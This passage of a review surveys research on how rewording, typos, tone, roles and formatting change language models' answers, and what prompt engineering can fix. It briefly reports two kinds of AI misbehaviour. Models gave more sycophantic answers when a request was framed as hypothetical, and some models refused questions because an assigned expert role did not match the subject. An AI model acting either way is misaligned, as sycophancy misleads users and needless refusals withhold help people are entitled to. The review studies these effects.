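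*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid grading. Some grading methods look for an exact string and reject correct answers that are worded differently. Others compare the probabilities the model gives to the permitted options, without letting it write an answer. If a model is most likely to begin with "The answer is", its probabilities for the bare letters A to D may poorly predict the answer it would have written. Sclar and colleagues' main results also came from ranking the permitted answers by probability.

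Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored answers by comparing probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they instead let the model write its answer and had another language model judge whether it matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

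Human markers largely agreed with the judge, which suggests that its scores were not steady simply because it accepted almost any answer. On mathematics problems, a rule-based grader that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly steady scores. Hua and colleagues conclude that grading methods may explain more of the reported sensitivity than weaknesses in the models.

Their human markers also found variation that better grading doesn't remove. They marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Although the software always picked the top-scoring token, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under every template. The figure was 52% for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 88% for SimpleQA.

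Twelve identical verdicts is a demanding standard. If each answer had an independent 2.6% chance of getting an unusual verdict, only 73% of questions would have none, since $(1-0.026)^{12} \approx 0.73$. A single rewording therefore seldom changes whether an answer is right, but a user who tried a dozen would see a change on about one question in four. The test could also miss some changes, because different wrong answers all get the same verdict.

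### Synonyms, sentence structure and typos

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of paraphrase on 23 models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion weights. One version of each question replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. The table gives the average loss.

| Test | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
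|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.7 points | 1.6 points |
| SQuAD, finding an answer in a passage | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
| AMEGA, open questions on clinical cases | 1.25 of 50 marks | 0.54 of 50 marks |

Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU scores much more, but the replacements weren't always equivalent. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Goal-setting" became "Objective-establishing". A psychology student might hesitate too, because "hierarchy of needs" is the name of the theory. The 18 models that had scored above 60% on the original questions each lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points. One would expect such similar losses among very different models if the rewriting had damaged a fixed share of the questions.

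Romanou and colleagues checked more carefully that their changes left the meaning intact. They altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways:

- Word errors include typos, extra spaces, split or merged words and missing small words.
- Padding adds characters such as quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt.
- Added context includes personas and emotional phrases.
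- Paraphrases came from GPT-4o, and both people and a judge model reviewed them.

The table gives the loss in percentage points from the original prompt to the worst version of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Word errors | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
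| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Paraphrasing lowered the scores of four of these five models by less than a point, which supports the view that clumsy synonyms inflated the 7.7-point loss on MMLU. But Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may also write paraphrases that are unusually easy for other models. Taking the worst version of each kind overstates the loss a typical user would experience, and chance affects which version is worst.

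The most harmful kind of rewording depends on the task, and in some tasks sentence structure can matter more than synonyms. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested a prompt that asked a model to label texts from an investor's point of view. Rearranging the prompt's clauses shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Synonyms shifted them by only 3 points, which could be due to chance.

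Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for features of prompts that give steady results. They took 12,000 instructions, including requests for code, stories and calculations, and had a model rewrite each one in ten ways. One model, Qwen-plus, answered all 132,000 prompts, and another scored the answers from 1 to 100. If $\mu$ is the average score for the 11 versions of an instruction and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, the best-fitting line is

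$$\mu = 93.6 - 1.083\,\sigma$$

An instruction with a standard deviation of 5 would average about 88, and one with a standard deviation of 20 would average about 72. The line accounts for 70% of the variation in average scores. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, a term that usually describes how results change with model size. But their law compares instructions given to one model, so it doesn't show that better models are steadier.

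Part of the relationship between average score and variation is arithmetic. Scores can't exceed 100, so when an instruction's average is near the top, its scores have little room to vary. If ten versions score 95 and the eleventh scores 20, that one failure lowers the average to 88 and raises the standard deviation to about 22. Some of the rewritten prompts also added irrelevant history or were deliberately vague, which would make a request harder for people too.

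### Framing and emphasis

There is less evidence on tone and framing. In mid-2026 a small team on a training programme spent five days testing their effect on alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The team gave 14 models, from weak to leading ones, seven basic prompts that tested honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It rewrote the prompts in 26 ways, from small formatting changes to shifts in sentiment, and ran every version several times.

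Most effects were inconsistent across models and tests. In the sycophancy test, however, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's score more than repeating the original did. Presenting a request as hypothetical consistently made the answers more sycophantic. More capable models changed less in this case, but a few weak Llama models accounted for most of that trend. The results are a reason to vary the prompts in larger evaluations, but each test had only two or three basic prompts, too few to measure how much framing matters.

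A small change of emphasis in a prompt can also alter a scientific result. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table showing how the activity of many genes differed between two conditions. Each model picked the top 20 genes under two nearly equivalent prompts, one with slightly more emphasis on statistical significance and the other with slightly more on the size of the difference. Riasat compared the two lists using the Jaccard index, the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

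The index was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini 3 and 1.00 for Claude. For two lists of 20 genes, that means 17, 3 and 20 shared genes respectively. The models gave almost the same answers over ten runs, so random sampling cannot explain Gemini's change. A scientist who repeated only one of the prompts would not have noticed this change.

Gemini may have followed the difference in emphasis, since significance and size can produce different rankings. Claude was perfectly consistent but not reliable, since in a separate check it named 20 genes per run that were not in the table.

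### How a small change can alter an answer

The simplest explanation is that two tokens have nearly equal scores. Suppose the score for "Yes" is 0.2 higher than the score for "No", and no other token matters. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "Yes" about 55% of the time. If a rewording lowers the score for "Yes" by 0.4, that falls to about 45%. At a temperature of zero, the same rewording changes the answer from always "Yes" to always "No". The rest of the response follows from the first word, so a small change in the scores can lead to confident explanations that contradict each other.

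Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examine why the scores shift at all. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns the prompt into a new vector. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the vectors for two prompts with the same meaning, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ the probabilities that the model then gives to a particular next token. If the vectors are close together, then approximately

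$$|\log p_1 - \log p_0| \;\le\; \lVert g\rVert \times \lVert h_1 - h_0\rVert$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which measures how strongly the log probability responds to small changes in the vector. If its length is 0.02 and the distance between the vectors is 70, the log probabilities can differ by up to 1.4, so one probability could be about four times the other.

Liu and Chu found that language models move prompts with the same meaning further apart as they process them, whereas image classifiers tend to move pictures of the same kind of object closer together. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the upper limit from rising. They suggest that models fit each wording separately during training instead of learning to treat equivalent wordings alike.

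In a model with 4 billion weights, typos pushed the vectors furthest apart, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. Typos probably have the largest effect because they break familiar words into unusual tokens, whereas a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact. This fits the results in *Brittlebench*, where word errors reduced performance more than paraphrases did.

The formula gives only an upper limit, so two distant vectors can still lead to the same answer. Liu and Chu therefore forced the vectors to match at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced sensitivity. This shows that the distance matters, though making the vectors match would tend to bring the outputs together regardless of why they differed. None of the 11 models tested had more than 4 billion weights, so the explanation may not hold for leading models.

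Some prompts also allow more than one reasonable reading. In an example from Xie and colleagues, "Check the inputs" could mean checking the type of data or whether the values make sense, while "Validate function parameters" is clearer to a programmer. Xie and colleagues found that technical terms and explicit instructions were more common in prompts with high, steady scores. Methods for reducing sensitivity often make requests more specific in the same way.

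### People also react to wording

Survey researchers have long known that small changes to a question can change people's answers, so comparing models with people can show how much of the sensitivity is specific to models. Li and colleagues gave five open models tasks such as rating how offensive a comment is or naming the emotion in a text. They changed the instructions in dozens of ways and collected 100 responses to each version for every text. For two of the tasks, they also gave people ten versions of the instructions, with ten annotators responding to each version for every text.

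The researchers measured how far rewording the instructions shifted the distribution of labels, with zero meaning no change. The average shift was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. Most of the human figure evidently came from having only ten annotators per text, because even a trivial change of conjunction gave about 0.31 for people, compared with 0.02 to 0.10 for the models. The higher average therefore doesn't mean that people were more sensitive. The shift varied much more between rewordings for models, with a standard deviation of 0.14 against 0.03 for people.

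People and models both changed their answers when given a new set of labels, which is reasonable because different labels can require different judgments. People reacted less than the models to typos and to reversing the order of the labels. Still, reversing the order changed people's offensiveness ratings, and one version with misspelt labels changed their answers in the emotion task, both by more than chance would explain. Telling annotators to be careful affected people's emotion labels more than the models'.

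Ambiguous texts probably account for some of these changes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models' labels generally varied more between prompts when human coders also disagreed about the text, although the pattern differed between models. If a comment could be either a joke or an insult, a change of label may reflect real uncertainty. A changed answer to a factual question is still a problem, because a typo in the prompt doesn't change the correct answer.

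### What remains, and whether newer models are steadier

Better grading removes most of the very large score differences caused by formatting, and ambiguous tasks explain some of the rest. Neither fully explains why typos lower scores on multiple-choice questions, because a typo doesn't change the form of the answer, and reviewers found that nearly all the altered questions still contained everything needed to answer them. Even after these corrections, word errors seem to lower accuracy by several points, and difficult questions can still get different answers when worded differently.

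Newer and larger models seem steadier when only the formatting changes. Padding lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by less than 2 points, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by almost 22. Qwen-2.5-72B was by far the steadiest of the four models in Mehta's test, and Llama 3.3 70B was the steadiest of the five that Li and colleagues tested. Part of this improvement is probably that these models follow the requested format better.

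Progress on typos is less clear. Word errors lowered Claude's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3, similar to the drops for the open models. Paraphrases also lowered GPT-5's score more than any other model's in *Brittlebench*. However, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its usual settings.

Kostić and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms lowered larger models' scores more than smaller models' on MMLU, but less on the other two tests. The MMLU result is partly misleading, because the smallest models scored so low on the original questions that their scores could not fall much further. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, scored 25.7% and lost only 0.9 points.

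Step-by-step reasoning makes answers more accurate but only slightly less sensitive to wording. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering, three kinds of word error lowered its score by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without reasoning. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the older GPT-4o on 100 school mathematics problems. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 42% to 90%, but adding typos lowered it to 70%.

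Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are both from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger models. The mid-2026 alignment test included newer models but found no clear overall link between a model's ability and its sensitivity to wording.

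## What can prompt engineering fix?

Prompt engineering means choosing a prompt's wording, examples and format to get better output. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites a survey that identified 58 techniques. The best-known techniques add little to the accuracy of recent models, partly because these models now do by default what the techniques were designed to make them do. Asking for honesty, sources or brevity can change an answer considerably, but does not always improve it.

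### Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

Many guides advise users to put a few sample questions with answers before the real question, or to add "Let's think step by step". In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried both on 1,300 school mathematics problems with three small models: Mathstral, trained for mathematical reasoning; Qwen2.5, a general model that is good at reasoning; and Llama 3.1, a general model without special training in mathematical reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

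| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Best result with human-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The step-by-step phrase raised Llama's score by 14 points but raised the other two models' scores by only about 2. Worked examples also helped Llama, but they lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract a model that reasons well by making it copy someone else's style and format. In support of this, nearly all of Mathstral's loss disappeared when the examples were its own solutions.

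Models that reason without being asked also make the benefit of step-by-step prompting hard to measure. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared step-by-step answers with two kinds of direct answer. They got one kind by telling the model to give only the final answer, and the other by writing the opening of the answer themselves and cutting the model off after 16 more tokens. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode off, wrote a long reply to 79% of the competition mathematics problems even when told to give only the final answer. Step-by-step prompting therefore gained only 2.7 points over the requested direct answers, but 16.0 points over the forced ones.

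If the long replies were as good as step-by-step answers and the short ones no better than forced answers, only the problems with short replies could gain from the prompt:

$$16.0 \times (1 - 0.79) \approx 3.4$$

This is close to the measured 2.7. Reasoning still helps this model a great deal, but asking for it adds little because the model usually reasons without being asked. The current flagship models of three leading developers reason by default, and users can no longer switch reasoning off.

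Examples can stop a model from reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues showed 29 open models five example questions with only their answers, the share of long replies on school mathematics fell from 44% to 4%, and average accuracy dropped by 5.7 points. When the models had no room to reason, with or without the examples, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

Step-by-step prompting did little for factual questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain was 0.7 points.

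### Expert roles

Telling a chatbot to act as a tax expert or a physicist also does little for accuracy. The Wharton business school tested such roles on six models, using about 500 very hard questions in science, engineering and law. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy, even when the expertise matched the subject. Asking models to answer like a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six. When given the wrong kind of expert role, some models declined to answer because the role lacked the relevant expertise, sometimes in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

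Giving a chatbot a role may do more harm on factual questions than on other tasks. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which expert roles lowered performance on tasks that required recalling knowledge.

Giving a chatbot an expert role changes how its answers read. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared answers to 1,140 open-ended questions with and without 38 expert roles. The roles made answers more expert but less clear, and worked best for requests for advice and in medicine and psychology. Users can therefore use a role to set the level of an explanation, but can't rely on it to correct factual errors.

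### Politeness, threats and flattery

The idea that rudeness helps comes largely from *Mind Your Tone* by Dobariya and Kumar (2025), which tested GPT-4o. The model got 84.8% of questions right after very rude prompts and 80.8% after very polite ones. But the test had only 50 questions, so the gap was two questions. In a follow-up paper, also called *Mind Your Tone* (2026), they ran the 50 questions ten more times per tone, and the gap shrank to 0.4 points.

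The follow-up also used 570 questions from MMLU and added flattery and threats, such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Threat | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
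| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 78.1 |

Threats lowered the scores of three models by up to 11 points and raised the fourth model's score by 1.3. Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score by 10 points. The two models with large changes in score are small and cheap. Every prompt required a single-letter answer with no explanation.

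Other researchers found smaller effects. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that rudeness lowered two models' accuracy on some humanities questions, but the effects of tone mostly disappeared when they pooled the results across subject areas. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put sentences expressing fear, anger or happiness before questions from six benchmarks, and accuracy usually changed very little.

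A prompt's wording can have a large effect on individual questions even when its average effect is near zero. In Wharton's *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 very difficult science questions, repeating each question 100 times with each prompt. On one question, GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often after "Please answer the following question" than after "I order you to answer the following question". On another, the order did better by 63 points. Across all the questions, GPT-4o did equally well with both wordings. Users can't exploit these differences because nobody can tell in advance which wording will work better for a given question.

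The same report found a more practical benefit from telling the model how to format its answer, which made it more consistent. Without that instruction, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 points, while the share it got right on most attempts hardly changed.

### "Say if you are unsure" and "cite your sources"

Guides to reducing hallucinations often recommend explicit limits. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests adding "Use only verifiable data from the source. Do not speculate" to a request for a summary, but gives no measurements.

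Models still make errors when prompts include such instructions. AA-Omniscience tells every model to answer only if it is confident, yet Claude Fable 5.2 often guesses, while Gemini 4 Argon rarely does. This difference suggests that training matters more than the instruction. In Vectara's test, leading models also added unsupported details despite being told to use only the supplied text. Neither test runs the models without the instruction, so the results don't show how many errors the instructions prevent.

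Asking for sources can make things worse if the chatbot has no search tool. The models in Naser's test gave formal references only when the prompt asked for them, and they invented many of those references. Even with search, asking for particular sources can produce empty attributions. Gemini credited broadcasters without linking to their pages, and the EBU suspected that this kind of request was the cause.

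Explicitly asking for a search helps, because a prompt is more useful when it makes the chatbot search. Instructions can also improve citations in text based on retrieved pages, as happened when Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's report writer not to use anything without a citation.

### Brevity and the Open Data Institute's study

*Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, found that most models gave more false information when told to be concise. Language models graded the answers, and they tend to score longer ones higher. The researchers therefore checked by hand 50 verdicts on concise answers and 50 on ordinary ones. They found three errors in each group, which rules out a large bias but not a small one. A short answer may leave too little room to correct a false assumption in the question, or to reason before answering.

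A British study, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), is often cited for the same effect. It contains 22,066 questions about government services, compiled for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a London research organisation. A language model wrote the questions and expected answers from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, imitating the way people ask for advice on Reddit. The researchers put 7,355 of the questions to seven models and 500 to four OpenAI models.

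Another language model split each answer into single claims and checked them against the expected answer. If the expected answer has $K$ facts and the chatbot makes $\hat K$ claims, of which $S$ have support, then

$$P = \frac{S}{\hat K} \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For example, if the expected answer has 8 facts and the chatbot makes 16 claims, 12 of them supported, $P$ is 75%, $R$ is 100% and the score is 86%. The table gives average scores in percent and how many more claims, on average, a chatbot made than there were facts in the expected answer. The last two columns are for prompts that included three sample questions and answers.

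| Model | Score | Extra claims | Score with samples | Extra claims with samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 87.3 | 16.6 | 86.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7 | 6.7 | 84.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2 | 8.4 | 79.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.9 | 6.6 | 86.0 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5 | 5.4 | 80.3 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0 | 14.2 | 82.0 | 12.5 |
| o3 | 81.0 | 14.0 | 78.0 | 15.1 |
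| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7 | 11.8 | 75.4 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.7 | 7.5 | 80.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 8.5 | 79.7 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.5 | 5.7 | 79.9 | 7.5 |

Without samples, the median score was between 86% and 96%, higher than these averages, so a minority of very poor answers pulled the averages down. In one example from the Open Data Institute, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly said that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. In another, Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland, where it isn't. The models almost never declined to answer. The highest refusal rate, with or without samples, was 1.6%, and the software that detected refusals wrongly flagged about 0.7% of ordinary answers as refusals.

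A true claim counts as unsupported if the expected answer leaves it out, so a score of 87% doesn't mean that 13% of the claims were false. The scores may also be too high. Even if Claude's answers included every expected fact, its score would require at least 77% of its claims to be supported, yet it made about 17 more claims than the expected answers had facts. Either Claude often repeated itself or the judge, the small Llama 3.1 8B, marked too many claims as supported.

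The ODI says that accuracy dropped when researchers forced models to be more concise. But the researchers added three sample answers, not a separate instruction to be brief, and five models' answers got longer. Of the six models whose answers got shorter, five scored lower, by 0.6 to 4.5 points. An answer can also lose points by omitting an expected fact, so the drop doesn't prove that shorter answers contained more falsehoods. For the four OpenAI models that answered only 500 questions, chance could explain the changes in either direction. *Phare* tested an instruction to be brief, so it is better evidence against asking for brevity.

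### System prompts and automatic prompt search

A company can spare its users this work by writing good instructions once, in the system prompt. Praising the model there seems to have little effect. When Meincke and colleagues removed the line "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly", average performance did not noticeably change. Specific rules can have more effect, depending on the model. Different rules on when to search changed how often o4-mini searched but hardly affected GPT-5.3-chat.

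Developers can also let software look for a better prompt. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) describes prompt engineering as optimising a prompt for one model, task and set of data, often by brute force. For the ferry company's chatbot, a search could work like this:

1. The developer collects passengers' questions with correct answers and sets some aside for a final test.
2. Software runs the current prompt on the other questions and scores the answers.
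3. A second language model reads the failures and writes several new versions of the prompt. If the chatbot has been quoting adult fares for children, one version might tell it to check the passenger's age first.
4. The software scores every version and keeps the best for the next round.
5. After the last round, the developer tries the winning prompt on the questions set aside.

The last step guards against choosing a prompt that scored well by luck. Suppose the software tests 20 prompts, each on a different set of 50 questions, and every prompt would answer 80% correctly in the long run. The best of them will typically score about 90% by chance alone. A winning prompt may also fail after the company changes models, since formats that suit one model often don't suit another.

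Software can choose the wording for each question. Zhao and colleagues tried six emotional openings on a set of training questions, recorded which ones led to correct answers, and trained a small network to pick an opening for each new question. Picking the opening this way gave more reliable gains than using one emotion throughout, although the emotions had little effect on average.

### Combining several wordings

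A developer can make results depend less on the prompt's exact wording instead of searching for the best wording. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for doing this on eight open models with 1.5 billion to 9 billion weights. The study used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each in ten formats, and measured the spread in results between the best and worst formats.

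| Method | Models with a significantly smaller spread, of 8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 | Higher |
| Averaging probabilities over several formats | 4 | Lower |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1 | Much higher |

Batch calibration corrects a format's general bias towards one label. For each label $y$, the software subtracts the average log probability over a batch of texts from the log probability for the text at hand, $x$:

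$$\log p(y \mid x) - \overline{\log p(y)}$$

Suppose a prompt format makes a model label too many comments "offensive". For one comment, the log probabilities are −0.6 for "offensive" and −0.8 for "harmless", so the model would label it "offensive". If the batch averages are −0.3 and −1.5, subtracting them gives corrected scores of −0.3 and 0.7, and the label becomes "harmless". The method needs almost no extra computation, but it assumes that the labels are about equally common. Its advantage shrank when 90% of the examples had the same label, and it can't be used for free-form answers.

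Fine-tuning on varied formats taught the models the tasks but rarely made them more consistent across formats. The researchers also tried adding a penalty for giving different answers to differently formatted versions of the same question. This led to lower accuracy and a larger spread than fine-tuning without the penalty.

With averaging, one bad format can make the answer wrong. If three formats give the correct answer to a yes-or-no question probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, the average is about 0.42 and the wrong answer wins. If each format gets one vote, the correct answer wins two to one. Voting also works with commercial models that don't provide probabilities. On ten tasks, it cut the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3.

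Voting made the answers steadier but raised each model's accuracy by only 0.1 points. It also multiplies the computation needed, because the model has to answer every version of the prompt.

### Is prompt engineering fading?

Pushkin and colleagues expect human-written prompts such as "Let's think step by step" to become obsolete, as the hand-designed features of early machine learning did once models could learn their own. Developers' flagship models now reason without being asked, which supports this prediction. The developers' written advice has changed less. According to Knowledge at Wharton, guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often still encourages users to assign roles. Assigning a role is a reasonable way to set a tone, but the Wharton tests give no reason to do it for accuracy.

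*Context Engineering* (2026) argues that prompt engineering still works when one person asks a model one question, so declaring it dead is a mistake. It argues that companies running several AI agents must also design everything else the model receives, including documents, tool results and earlier messages. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* compares prompting to spreadsheet modelling in the early days of the personal computer, a skill that determined how much people gained from the new tool.

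The evidence on factual errors favours changing a chatbot's context over changing its instructions. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate in HalluHard, a far larger gain than any role or tone has produced. In a direct comparison by Hirsch and colleagues, giving AI-Q's report writer the original passages instead of notes raised citation precision almost twice as much as telling it to use nothing without a citation, though both changes raised recall about equally.

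Even with better models, users will still need to supply facts that only they know. In the ODI's study, Qwen3-32B told a small charity to follow the standard tax deadline without asking about its legal form. The legal form determines which return the charity must file and when. A better chatbot would have asked for it, but even Qwen3-32B would have had a fair chance of answering correctly if the user had included it in the question.
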